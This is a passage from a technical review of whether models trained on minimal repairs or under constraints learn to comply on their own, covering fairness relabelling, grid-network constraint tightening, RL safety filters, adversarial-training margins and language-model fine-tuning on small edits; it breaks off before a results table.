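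The modified version often outperformed the original with absolute error. For example, with a weight of 0.5 on the crime data, it explained 46.7% of the variation, compared with 34.2% for the original, and had a smaller violation. However, the proof doesn't cover that weight, so its guarantee doesn't explain the improvement.

### Which labels to flip

Earlier research on fairness had already found a sensible way to choose between equally small repairs. The 2009 paper *Classifying without discriminating* proposed making the "least intrusive modifications" that remove bias from a dataset, then training an ordinary classifier on the result.

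Kamiran and Calders (2011) extended the approach in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*. In their example of ten job applicants, four of the five men were accepted but only two of the five women. Changing one man's label to rejected and one woman's to accepted would make the rates equal. They choose whose labels to change with a ranker, a model that scores how likely each applicant is to be accepted. According to the online guide *Pre-processing Algorithms*, the method promotes the highest-scoring rejected members of the disadvantaged group and demotes the lowest-scoring accepted members of the favoured group until the rates match.

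These people are closest to the classifier's decision boundary, where its prediction switches from rejection to acceptance. The constraint has a separate boundary, which concerns the acceptance rates of the two groups. The new labels are plausible given these people's other characteristics, so they should be easier for a model to learn than arbitrary changes. Kamiran and Calders report that this relabelling greatly reduced discrimination on unmodified test data with little loss of accuracy. A related method, which duplicates or drops borderline cases, also worked well.

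They also found that deleting a sensitive attribute, such as ethnicity, didn't always remove the discrimination, because other attributes can stand in for the deleted one. So a classifier can comply with a ban on using ethnicity and still treat ethnic groups differently, an early example of narrow compliance.

### Meeting a constraint only on the training data

In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) measured how well compliance carries over to new examples. They imposed constraints during training, without repairing any labels. For example, a classifier predicting high incomes had to give each of four groups a positive prediction at least 80% as often as the population overall.

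On three of the four datasets, the classifiers met their constraints on the training data but, on average, violated them on the test data. The largest violation rose from 0 to 0.022 in predicting crime rates and from 0 to 0.011 in predicting incomes. In predicting reoffending, the classifier had a slack of 0.005 on the training data and a violation of 0.038 on the test data. Without constraints, the test violations were 0.300, 0.075 and 0.046, so training with constraints removed most of the violation in the first two tasks but very little in the third.

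Low slack explains part of this. A classifier that only just meets a constraint on one sample of people has roughly an even chance of failing it on another, even if it hasn't overfitted, and overfitting makes failure more likely.

To reduce violations, Cotter and colleagues used half the training data to fit the model and the other half to decide how heavily to penalize violations. The violation fell from 0.011 to 0.005 on the income task and from 0.038 to 0.004 on the reoffending task, while the crime classifier satisfied its constraint with 0.008 to spare. Test error rose in all three tasks, for example from 17.3% to 19.9% for crime. The fourth task, matching business records, showed almost no improvement.

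*Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* (2023) reports that splitting the data only marginally changed how often an income classifier complied with its constraints. The paper's own method adjusts the constraints so they hold on new data with a probability the user chooses, and it achieved the chosen rates.

### Tightening the limits in advance

The best measurements of margin targets come from Zhao and colleagues, who trained electricity-grid networks with tightened limits. The table shows how results under the original limits changed for a 118-node grid as they tightened each limit by a larger percentage.

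| Tightening | Test solutions that complied | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.34% | – |
| 1% | 80.87% | 0.19% |
| 3% | 98.60% | 0.28% |
| 5% | 99.94% | 0.40% |
| 7% | 100% | 0.50% |

With no tightening, nearly half the solutions broke a limit, although every training solution complied and the loss penalized violations. The violation rates roughly match the normal-error formula for margins. For an error with a standard deviation of 1.4% of the limit, the formula would give rates of 50%, 24%, 1.6% and 0.02% for the first four rows. The observed rates were 46%, 19%, 1.4% and 0.06%.

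Violations were also more common when more of the training solutions lay on the boundary. In a 300-node grid, the cheapest solution was at a limit in 6% of test cases when demand was low and in all of them when demand was high. A network trained without tightening complied in 91% of the low-demand cases and 78% of the high-demand cases.

Random testing missed some severe failures. The network trained for the 118-node grid with 7% tightening complied in all 10,000 test cases, but a search for the worst input found one where it exceeded a limit by 44%. For the 300-node grid, the worst excess was 253%. These inputs were at the extremes of the demand range, which random sampling rarely reaches. Zhao and colleagues then repeatedly added training examples around the worst inputs until the largest error was within the margin. The resulting networks complied for every input in the range and added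 up to 0.43% to the cost at 7% tightening.

A developer can't always choose a margin this large. If the limits are too tight, some levels of demand have no permitted solution. The largest safe tightening was 7.0% for a 30-node grid and 16.7% for the 118-node one. The required margin can also grow quickly when a constraint depends on many outputs. *DeepOPF+* (Zhao, Pan and colleagues, 2020) proved that a margin is sufficient if it equals the neural network's largest prediction error multiplied by a factor that depends on the power line. This factor reached 52 in the 118-node grid, because errors at many generators can add up on one line.

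### Making projection part of the model

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 instead add a final step that moves the network's output to a permitted value. They do this mainly because penalizing violations during training doesn't guarantee compliance, as *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025) explains. That paper uses HardNet, whose last layer projects outputs onto the permitted set. Under linear constraints, HardNet can still approximate any continuous function that satisfies them. *Pinet* (2025) includes a similar layer during training and guarantees compliance with convex constraints. *HardNet++* (2026) handles nonlinear constraints with repeated corrections that approach the permitted set.

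*Improving Feasibility via Fast Autoencoder-Based Projections* (2026) also reports good results for projection. Among the optimization methods it compares, one that projects its solutions met the constraints every time on three kinds of problem, while one that penalizes violations met them 75.8%, 38.0% and 57.3% of the time.

Neither tightening nor projection has become standard for every problem. Projection needs no estimate of the model's worst error, but it requires expressing the constraint mathematically and computing the correction for every output. Zhao and colleagues chose tightening because they considered projection too slow for grid operators, who may need to solve a thousand problems in five minutes.

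A projection layer may not teach a model to comply without it. If the limit is 100, raw outputs of 120 and 150 both become 100, so the loss is the same for both and training doesn't push the raw output down. The network can keep producing 120 indefinitely, and would break the limit as soon as someone removed the layer. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) instead maps outputs strictly inside the limit, and a map of this kind can keep different raw outputs distinct.

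## Do controllers corrected by a safety filter learn to stay away from the limit?

Many robots have the same difficulty as networks with a projection layer because they run with a safety filter. The controller, usually a neural network, proposes an action such as a speed. If the action is unsafe, the filter replaces it with a safe one before the robot carries it out. In the most common design, the replacement is the nearest safe action. Engineers often keep the filter on while the controller trains by reinforcement learning, so that it can practise without crashing. The controller might learn to propose safe actions, or it might keep proposing unsafe ones that the filter corrects every time.

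An action counts as safe only if the robot can also stay safe afterwards. A robot that can slow down by 2 metres per second every second needs 4 metres to stop from 4 metres per second, and 1 metre to stop from 2 metres per second. A good filter therefore lowers the speed limit as the robot approaches a wall. A robot that always drives at the highest permitted speed leaves no margin in its actions, but it will never hit the wall if the filter's calculations are right.

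### Why every speed over the limit earns the same

Suppose a delivery robot may travel at up to 10 km/h but works best at 6, because it spills its load at higher speeds. Its reward at speed $v$ is $-(v-6)^2$. If the controller proposes 15 km/h, the filter cuts the speed to 10 and the reward is −16. Proposals of 12 and 30 also earn −16, so training doesn't favor any of these proposals over the others, as with a projection layer. The controller can learn that slower is better only by proposing speeds below 10, which it rarely does if its proposals vary only slightly around 15.

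*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. When an action has several components, such as the thrusts of two rotors, the controller loses only part of the learning signal. It can still learn which way to move along the boundary, but not whether to move inward, and it can get stuck in a corner where two limits meet.

How the filter affects training depends on where engineers place it. Many algorithms train a critic, a second network that estimates how much reward an action will lead to, and then adjust the controller to raise that estimate.

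In one design, the filter is part of the environment. The learning algorithm doesn't change, and the critic learns from experience what happens when the controller proposes 15 km/h. A perfect critic would give every proposal above 10 the same value, so its slope there would be zero and the controller would stop improving. A real critic's errors can leave enough slope for the controller to keep moving. Markgraf and colleagues demonstrated the zero-slope problem with a well-trained critic for a single state of a simulated drone. After 50 updates, the proposed action was still unsafe, and the filter corrected it to a safe action that was not the best one.

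In the other design, the filter is the last step of the policy, the rule by which the controller chooses its actions. The critic then rates only safe actions, and training works backwards through the filter. If $a$ is the proposal, $\Phi(a)$ the filtered action and $Q$ the critic's estimate, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dQ}{da} = \frac{dQ}{d\Phi} \cdot \frac{d\Phi}{da}.$$

In the robot example, the first factor is −8 at the limit, which has the correct sign for slowing the robot down. But $\Phi(a)$ stays at 10 for every proposal above 10, so the second factor is zero and so is the product. Errors in the critic can't make the product nonzero, because the zero comes from the filter.

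Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable reward is the same whether the filter is in the environment or in the policy. For algorithms whose critic rates situations but not actions, even the training updates are identical. They also tested TD3, whose critic does rate actions. Without any remedy, TD3 usually did better with the filter in the environment, and several runs with the filter in the policy failed to converge.

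### Charging for the size of the correction

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter steps in:

$$w\,(a - \Phi(a))^2,$$

where $w$ sets the weight of the penalty. With $w = 1$, a proposal of 15 km/h costs an extra 25 and a proposal of 12 costs an extra 4, so the controller now has a reason to slow down. Once its proposals are close to 10, random variation takes some of them below the limit, where the ordinary reward favours going slower still.

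The penalty is zero at the limit, so it doesn't directly reward slack. This matters when the task favours speed. Suppose the robot would work best at 14 km/h, with a reward of $-(v-14)^2$. If the controller's proposals don't vary, the best one is exactly 10 km/h, whatever the penalty weight $w$. If they vary with a standard deviation of 1 km/h, the best average proposal with $w = 1$ is 10.8 km/h, and the filter corrects 79% of proposals. With $w = 100$, the best average is 8.7 km/h and the filter corrects 10%. The controller leaves slack only because its proposals vary and exceeding the limit is heavily penalised.

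When the filter is part of the policy, developers can instead add the squared distance between the proposed and filtered actions directly to the training loss. This term is a squared error with the nearest safe action as the target, so it is the closest equivalent in control to fine-tuning on minimal repairs. As Markgraf and colleagues point out, it therefore stops pushing the action once the action reaches the boundary of the safe set. They propose training a second critic to predict the sum of all future penalties, and in a demonstration on one state of a navigation task, this moved the action inside the boundary.

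Their experiments covered four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, steadying a drone, steering around obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. The table compares TD3 without a penalty to TD3 with the heaviest penalty they tried ($w = 2$), both with the filter in the environment. Returns are total rewards, so less negative is better.

| Task | Filter interventions: no penalty, penalty | Return: no penalty, penalty |
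|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.01, 0 | −11.5, −45.5 |
| Drone | 194, 46 | −49.4, −42.8 |
| Navigation | 84, 97 | −34.2, −48.1 |
| Building energy | 17, 0 | −16.1, −20.9 |

Only the drone improved on both measures. The pendulum controller already rarely triggered the filter, so the penalty had almost nothing to correct. In the navigation task, an obstacle always stands between the start and the goal, so the best safe route passes close to it. The heavy penalty made that controller worse and more dependent on the filter, although a weight of 0.5 helped slightly. Results varied a lot between runs and algorithms. With the A2C algorithm, a weight of 0.5 cut the pendulum's interventions from 170 to 0.5 and improved its return from −177 to −25.

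The drone results also show the weakness of using the nearest safe action as a target. With the filter in the policy but no remedy applied, the filter intervened about 200 times and the return was −66. Penalizing the squared distance to the nearest safe action in the loss, with a weight of 2, improved the return to −49, but the filter still intervened 193 times. The controller probably proposed actions closer to the limit, but most were still over it. The second critic did better, with a return of −44 and 135 interventions.

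### Switching the filter off

Markgraf and colleagues always left the filter on, but Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, also tested what happened without it. Their simulated drone had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds. They set the position limits 5% inside the edges of that path, so the drone couldn't follow it perfectly without breaking the limits.

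They trained some controllers in the ordinary way, without a filter, and others with a filter, a penalty on the squared size of each correction, and a rule that every flight start from a safe state. The highest possible return was 250.

| Training | Return with filter on | Return with filter off |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
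| Filter, weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

Controllers trained with light penalties flew best with the filter but could barely fly without it, while those trained with heavy penalties flew equally well either way. These comparisons use return, which measures only how closely the drone followed its path. Without the filter, every controller broke the limits, even with a penalty weight of 100, which lowered the return to about 5% below the best. Heavier penalties did lead to fewer violations.

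Training with the filter was clearly worthwhile for a drone that keeps its filter afterward. The drone broke its limits in 83% of training steps with the ordinary method and in 0.22% with the filtered method at a weight of 1. The filtered method also reduced chattering, in which a controller repeatedly pushes against a limit and the filter pushes back, making the flight jerky. On a real drone flying a different course, the filtered method raised the return from 263.5 to 316.1 out of a possible 375.

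### A controller that ignores safety can be optimal

Theory would predict the drone's dependence on its filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a controller can ignore safety during training and still be as good as any safe controller, provided it always runs through the right filter.

Their theorem starts from the largest set of states in which the system can stay safe forever. An action is safe if it is certain to keep the system in that set. A perfect filter, which they also call least restrictive, always returns a safe action and never changes an action that was already safe.

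The central step of the proof is short. Write $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ for the safe actions in state $s$ and $\phi$ for the filter. Every filtered action is safe, and the controller can obtain any safe action by proposing it, so

$$\max_{a} Q(s, \phi(s,a)) = \max_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)} Q(s,a).$$

Choosing freely and then filtering gives the same best result as choosing only among safe actions. Because this holds at every step, the best long-run reward is also the same. By the theorem, the system also stays safe throughout training, and algorithms guaranteed to converge on ordinary problems of this type still converge with the filter in place.

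The result requires a perfect filter, bounded rewards and a safe starting state for every training run. The environment, reward and filter must also follow fixed rules. Real filters are only approximately perfect. Oh and colleagues tested two filters on a simulated car. One used a learned estimate of danger and allowed some violations. The other simulated the car's next moves to check that it could still stop safely, and had no violations. With either filter, the controllers' returns matched or exceeded those of two methods without a filter, one of which caps the expected number of violations.

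This guarantee applies to the controller and filter together. For the robot that works best at 14 km/h, proposals of 10, 15 and 30 km/h are all optimal, because the robot travels at 10 and earns the same reward in each case. Without the filter, only the proposal of 10 would keep to the limit. The theorem therefore allows an optimal controller to be extremely unsafe by itself.

Several robotics papers from 2026 accept this dependence and propose keeping the filter permanently. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, extend the theorem to two-player contests and test it with four-legged robots that try to reach each other's touchdown line. They require the same filter in training and in use. *FAITH* (2026) likewise puts no safety term in the controller's reward and lets the controller adapt to the filter's interventions. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026),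 in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, learn the filter alongside the controller and use both together. Their method reduced failures during training at least a hundredfold compared with the alternatives they tested. If a robot has a reliable permanent filter, it hardly matters whether the controller would comply alone, but a developer who retrains a language model on repaired outputs usually wants a model that no longer needs the repairs.

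### Charging for accidents that didn't happen

In *Learn With Imagination*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2023) want controllers that stay safe once the filter is gone. They argue that a filter that blocks every unsafe action also prevents the controller from learning to avoid danger, because the controller never experiences the consequences. Their method, S-3PO, keeps the filter during training but penalizes the controller for the violations that would have occurred without it.

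The method needs a danger score $\varphi$, which is positive in dangerous states, and a simulator that can predict the state $f(s,a)$ that follows an action. If the controller proposes $a$ and the filter substitutes $a^*$, the "imaginary cost" is

$$\Delta\varphi = \varphi(f(s,a)) - \varphi(f(s,a^*)).$$

S-3PO's imaginary cost measures how much more dangerous the proposed action would have been. Two corrections of the same size can have very different imaginary costs. Cutting the robot's speed by 2 km/h might prevent a light scrape in one corridor and a serious collision in another, but a penalty on the size of the correction would treat both corrections the same. S-3PO also requires the largest imaginary cost in each run to average zero or less across runs, whereas a penalty would trade the cost off against the reward.

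Sun and colleagues prove that if a training run has no imaginary cost, the same run without the filter has no violations. The filter never changed anything in that run, so removing it makes no difference. The proof requires every run to have no imaginary cost, but training guarantees this only on average. A single positive cost can send the unfiltered robot down a different path, where the proof no longer applies. The proof also assumes that the simulator matches the real robot exactly.

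Sun and colleagues trained simulated robots to reach goals while avoiding obstacles. After each round of training, they ran the controller for 10,000 steps without the filter. Violations in these tests fell to nearly zero, well below those of other safe-learning methods, with similar rewards. During training, the filter's interventions also fell almost to zero, while a controller trained with the same filter but no imaginary cost kept triggering it. That comparison is the most direct evidence that filtering alone doesn't teach a controller to avoid danger, and that the right additional signal can. In one task, replacing the imaginary cost with a cost based on the size of the correction led to more violations.

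These results are harder to compare with those of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues. A robot can usually go around an obstacle and still reach its goal, but the drone's assigned path lay partly outside its limits. This difference could explain much of why one set of controllers nearly complied without a filter and the other did not. Like the correction penalty, the imaginary cost is zero for every safe action, including one exactly at the limit, so it teaches a controller to stop crossing the limit but gives it no direct reason to keep a margin.

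### Fallback actions and interior points

A filter doesn't have to choose the nearest safe action. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes projection, which picks the nearest safe action, from replacement, which substitutes some other safe action, and masking, which lets the controller choose only from safe actions. Markgraf and colleagues also mention filters that map unsafe actions to points inside the safe set.

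Mapping proposals to the interior of the allowed range can restore the missing signal. Suppose the filter halves every proposed speed, so that proposals between 0 and 20 km/h become speeds between 0 and 10. Proposals of 12 and 15 now lead to different speeds, 6 and 7.5, and earn different rewards. This removes the aliasing, so a robot that works best at 6 km/h can learn to drive at that speed. But it learns to do so by proposing 12, which makes it completely dependent on the halving. A signal that points inward helps the controller comply without the filter only if the controller's own proposals also end up inside the limit.

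Replacement often uses a fallback action, such as braking to a halt. This makes aliasing worse in one respect, because all unsafe proposals in a given situation lead to the same fallback, whatever their direction. But it also means that crossing the limit lowers the reward. With a nearest-action filter and no penalty, the robot that works best at 14 km/h loses nothing by proposing 11, since it still travels at 10. If the filter stops the robot instead, the reward falls from −16 to −196. With proposals that vary by 1 km/h, the best average proposal is then about 8.1 km/h, almost 2 km/h below the limit, even though nobody specified a margin.

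Oh and colleagues used fallback filters in their experiments, so their high returns are evidence that replacement can work well, not just projection. The benefit of replacement depends on how unattractive the fallback is. If stopping reduces the robot's reward only slightly, training gives it little incentive to keep a margin, and if stopping is the best available action, the robot can propose something unsafe and let the filter stop it. A controller that starts far above the limit may not learn either, because almost every proposal leads to the same halt. But if training reaches the average of 8.1 km/h, the controller would exceed the limit in only about 3% of its actions with the filter off.

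## What does adversarial training show about examples placed just across the boundary?

A filter that picks the nearest safe action does little to make a controller keep a margin. But in image classification, training on examples that lie exactly on a boundary can push a model further from it. Researchers call this adversarial training and have tried many ways of choosing how far past the boundary the examples should lie.

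Tiny changes to an image, often too small for a person to notice, can make a classifier mistake a panda for a bucket. In adversarial training, developers search for such changes, called perturbations, and train the classifier to give the original label anyway. For an image $x$ with label $y$ and a perturbation $\delta$, the standard version solves

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

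The inner part finds the most damaging perturbation up to a size $\epsilon$, and the outer part adjusts the classifier's weights $\theta$ to reduce the damage. The usual search method, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes a fixed number of small steps that raise the loss, and moves the image back within the limit whenever the total perturbation exceeds $\epsilon$. Many experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and let each colour value change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Perturbation sizes below use this scale unless stated otherwise.

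A perturbed image can be pushed just inside the wrong class or deep into it, much as an answer repaired to meet a 100-word limit can be cut to 100 words or to 60. But adversarial training changes the input and keeps the correct label as the target, whereas output repair keeps the prompt and changes the target. The word limit is also fixed, while a classifier's decision boundary moves when the model's weights change.

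### Pushing the boundary away

In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) define an image's margin as the size of the "shortest successful perturbation", the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier wrong. They prove that training to lower the loss on the image with exactly that perturbation, with a suitable step size, increases the margin.

A one-dimensional example shows why. Let $L(\delta)$ be the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class when the image is perturbed by $\delta$. The classifier makes a mistake once $L$ reaches zero, so if $L(\delta) = \delta - 3$, the margin is 3. Training at $\delta = 3$ pushes $L(3)$ below zero, so the classifier now gets that perturbed image right and the first mistake must lie further out.

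Training at a fixed size of 8 does not guarantee this. $L(8)$ starts at 5. One update might change the function to $\delta - 5$, and another to $0.5\delta - 1$. Both lower $L(8)$ to 3, but the first increases the margin to 5 and the second cuts it to 2. More generally, Ding and colleagues show that standard adversarial training raises a lower bound on the margin when $\epsilon$ is smaller than the margin. When $\epsilon$ is larger, it raises only an upper bound, so the margin may shrink. Their method, max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, therefore uses the shortest successful perturbation for each image, updates it as the classifier changes, and stops once the margin exceeds a chosen cap.

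MMA training moves the decision boundary away from images, so training on boundary examples doesn't always produce bare compliance. The perturbed image is the classifier's nearest mistake, and training pushes the boundary past it. An answer trimmed to 100 words is instead the nearest success, and supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards it. MMA training also rarely runs out of examples, because there is usually another nearest mistake beyond the boundary however far it moves, so training can continue until it reaches the cap. A language model with a 100-word limit produces fewer violations as it improves, so a repair loop that acts only on violations eventually has nothing left to correct.

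Ding and colleagues checked the effect by tracking the margins of 500 training images, this time measuring perturbations by their overall length. After standard training with perturbations of length 2.5, 37.8% of the images had margins below 0.05, compared with 20.4% after MMA training. Standard training had enlarged many margins that were already large but left many of the difficult images almost on the boundary.

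Examples far past the boundary could also make training collapse. With perturbations of size 24, the standard method produced a classifier that labelled only 10.9% of unmodified images correctly, about the same as random guessing among ten classes. When Ding and colleagues raised the size gradually from zero to 24, accuracy reached 58.4%. MMA training with a cap of 32 reached 84.4%, because it did not need perturbations larger than each image's current margin.

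### Examples that are only just wrong

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, approach the same problem by stopping the search early. The standard search keeps raising the loss after the classifier has made a mistake, so a perturbed image can end up among images of another class. The classifier then has to give different labels to examples it represents in nearly the same way. Friendly adversarial training aims for the least damaging image that the classifier still gets clearly wrong:

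$$\tilde{x} = \arg\min_{\lVert x'-x\rVert \le \epsilon} \ell(x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \ell(x', y) - \min_{y'} \ell(x', y') \ge \rho.$$

Here $\ell(x', y)$ is the loss if $y$ is the label, and $\rho$ sets how clearly wrong the prediction must be. The formula resembles the one for a margin target, but it places the example a chosen distance on the wrong side of the boundary.

The method runs PGD until the classifier makes a mistake, then allows a few extra steps. If the classifier never makes one, PGD runs for all its steps and the method trains on the result. The early stop therefore applies only to images that the classifier still misclassifies under attack. Images it already handles well get strong perturbations, which keep the boundary away from them.

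Zhang and colleagues found that each extra step after the first mistake lowered clean accuracy, the share of unmodified images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy, the share it labels correctly under attack, rose for about two steps and then levelled off. A small overshoot was therefore useful, but further steps mostly just lowered clean accuracy.

The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10. The last two columns give robust accuracy under PGD and under C&W, an attack that uses a different loss. Zhang and colleagues took the figures for standard training from an earlier paper and ran the same tests on their own classifiers.

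| Training | Clean accuracy | Under PGD | Under C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.30% | 45.80% | 46.80% |
| Friendly, size up to 8 | 89.34% | 46.13% | 46.82% |
| Friendly, size up to 16 | 87.00% | 49.86% | 48.65% |

With perturbations of up to 8, the friendly method improved clean accuracy by two points with almost the same robustness. Doubling the maximum size eliminated that gain but increased robustness by about four points against PGD and two against C&W.

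### Stronger attacks

A weak attack can miss a classifier's mistakes and so overstate its robust accuracy. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) combined four attacks into a test called AutoAttack, which counts a classifier as wrong on an image if any of the four succeeds. They ran it on 49 classifiers from published defences. Robust accuracy was lower than reported for all but one, and more than ten points lower for 13.

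The MMA classifier's accuracy on adversarial images fell from a reported 47.18% to 41.44%. A classifier from standard adversarial training fell from 47.04% to 44.04%, leaving it more accurate than the MMA classifier on both adversarial and clean images. Different teams trained the two classifiers, so the choice of perturbation may not explain the whole gap.

The results for individual attacks suggest what went wrong. MMA training uses cross-entropy loss, and an attack guided by the same loss left the MMA classifier with 50.12% accuracy. An attack guided by a different loss cut that to 41.74%. The same two attacks left the standard classifier with almost equal accuracy, 44.75% and 44.28%. Part of the MMA classifier's apparent robustness therefore held only against the kind of attack it had trained on, which is a form of narrow compliance. The theorem assumes that training finds the shortest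 successful perturbation, but in practice a search only approximates it. If the search misses a nearby mistake, training doesn't push that mistake away. However, an MMA classifier trained and tested on perturbations of limited overall length kept nearly all of its reported robustness, 66.09% compared with 66.18%.

*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) describes a related method with a similar problem. The method gives more weight to images near the decision boundary, and measures nearness by how many PGD steps it takes to fool the classifier. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) showed that the resulting classifiers are vulnerable to an attack that rescales their scores. The original paper acknowledges that the method defends well against PGD but less well against some other attacks. Zhang and colleagues tested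 friendly training only with attacks older than AutoAttack, so the robust accuracies in their table may also be too high.

### More margin than robustness needs

Moving a decision boundary away from one class moves it towards another. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, found that adversarial training enlarges margins in some directions more than robustness requires, which lowers accuracy on clean inputs. Their method, helper-based adversarial training (HAT), adds examples with deliberately wrong labels to keep the boundary from moving too far.

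In *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2022) compared HAT with other methods under matched conditions and proposed their own. Their method perturbs the correctly classified images nearest the boundary by about 5, the middle group by 10 and the furthest by 15. It leaves misclassified images unperturbed and uses a second, less robust classifier to guide the training. The table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack, for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. TRADES, an older method, penalises differences between a classifier's predictions for clean and perturbed images.

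| Training | CIFAR-10: clean, attacked | SVHN: clean, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 83.50%, 47.67% | 92.47%, 50.12% |
| TRADES | 81.57%, 48.33% | 91.25%, 53.44% |
| HAT | 85.95%, 47.28% | 92.88%, 51.06% |
| Moderate margin | 85.32%, 48.49% | 93.45%, 52.13% |

On CIFAR-10, HAT recovered about 2.5 points of clean accuracy and lost 0.4 points of accuracy under attack. The moderate-margin method improved on standard training in both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack on both datasets. Some of the accuracy loss from adversarial training is therefore avoidable, but a tradeoff remains. On SVHN, TRADES was the most robust method and the least accurate. Liang and colleagues also found that TRADES produced the fewest images with small margins and the most with large ones.

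Wu and Yu (2019) report in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* that ordinary training increases the smallest margin, which helps accuracy, but reduces the average margin, which hurts robustness.

How much a margin reduces accuracy also depends on its direction. For linear classifiers, *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (2025) derives which directions in the data have the sharpest tradeoff between accuracy and robustness. Similarly, how much shortening an answer worsens it depends on which words are removed.

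### Margin size and difficult images in recent work

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes adversarial training as a way to enlarge the margin, and also uses small margins to detect attacks. Suppose the correct class leads by 6 points and the lead can change by at most 2 points per unit of perturbation. No perturbation smaller than 3 can then change the prediction. An attack of size 4 might succeed, but it can put the wrong class ahead by at most 2 points. A successful attack of limited size must therefore land close to the boundary, where a detector can look for it.

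An image's margin shouldn't grow indefinitely, because a large enough perturbation makes the original label wrong. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) gives an example in which the perturbation needed to fool a robust classifier was large enough that a person might briefly mistake the ship in the picture for a car. The distance at which the label becomes wrong varies from image to image, so a single perturbation size will be too large for some and too small for others.

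Some adversarial training methods give more weight to the images closest to the boundary, while others, including MMA training, give them smaller perturbations. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested how much these images matter. They selected the CIFAR-10 training images that a classifier labelled correctly but could be made to mislabel by a perturbation of 0.8 or less. They then trained classifiers with these images perturbed by only 0.8, or not perturbed, instead of the usual 8. Robustness hardly changed, and a suitably reduced perturbation improved clean accuracy. When they made the same reduction for the other images, robustness fell sharply.

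Liang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they changed the perturbation size for their nearest group from 3 to 7, robust accuracy under PGD rose only from 55.2% to 55.7%. Apparently, most of the robustness comes from images that have room for a margin, and training for a large margin on images that are already hard to classify adds little.

In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, Wang and Liu (2025) measured how much a perturbation changed the scores that a classifier gives to each class. After adversarial training, the scores changed less for images where the attack succeeded than for images where it failed. They conclude that the classifier had already learned, perhaps too well, to keep its scores stable when the difficult images were perturbed, and that the attacks succeeded because the boundary was too close to those images. A simpler explanation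 may be that these images had lower scores to begin with, since Liang and colleagues found that images near the boundary tend to have lower top scores. Wang and Liu's remedy, which makes scores change smoothly as a perturbation grows, has brought only modest gains. In figures that Wang and colleagues collected for CIFAR-10, it reached 82.27% clean accuracy and 50.75% under AutoAttack, compared with 82.09% and 50.72% for ReBAT, an earlier method.

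Wang and colleagues' method uses smaller perturbations for difficult images and adds a term that encourages smoother predictions. On CIFAR-10 it raised a small network's clean accuracy from 82.92% to 83.69% and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 47.94%. If language models respond similarly to repairs, a developer could cut a rambling answer to 90 words and a dense one to 98, and the model would still learn most of what a uniform ten-word margin would teach. This is a conjecture, because the experiments used only image classifiers, and an image can change by a fraction of a colour value while a text must change by at least a character.

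## Do language models trained on small edits of their own outputs comply in new situations?

Yakovleva and colleagues ran the closest test of minimal repairs in language models, using edits that average less than two tokens. Training on those edits alone raised a model's compliance with the trained instructions from 13% to 87%, and with instructions it had never trained on from 2% to 68%. A version that kept collecting new edits during training did better on the trained instructions (97%) but much worse on the unfamiliar ones (34%).

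### Two tokens at a time

The instructions come from *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that pairs 300 questions in maths, science and common sense with six instructions about the reasoning before the answer: use a given language, stay under a word limit, end with an exact disclaimer, write in JSON (a structured data format), use only capitals, or use no commas. Six open models followed such instructions in 15.6% of their reasoning, on average, but in 57.3% of their final answers when the instructions applied to those instead. When Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned one model on synthetic reasoning that followed the instructions, its score rose only from 11% to 27%.

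Yakovleva and colleagues started from Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Suppose a prompt tells the model to reason in Chinese and it begins in English. The editor, here GPT-5, rewrites the opening in Chinese, but the method keeps only the first token that differs from what the model wrote. The model then continues from that token. As long as its next token matches its original text, the method adds another corrected token. If the model later gives its final answer in Chinese too, another edit switches it back to English.

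Training targets only these corrected tokens, with an equally weighted KL penalty on the text that the model writes after each one.

The table compares both versions of this method with three alternatives: training on every token of the same edited traces, training on complete GPT-5 responses, and reinforcement learning with a reward for complying. The first three columns give the share of responses that complied. The last gives accuracy on 400 olympiad-level maths problems with no instruction about reasoning, to check whether training damaged other abilities.

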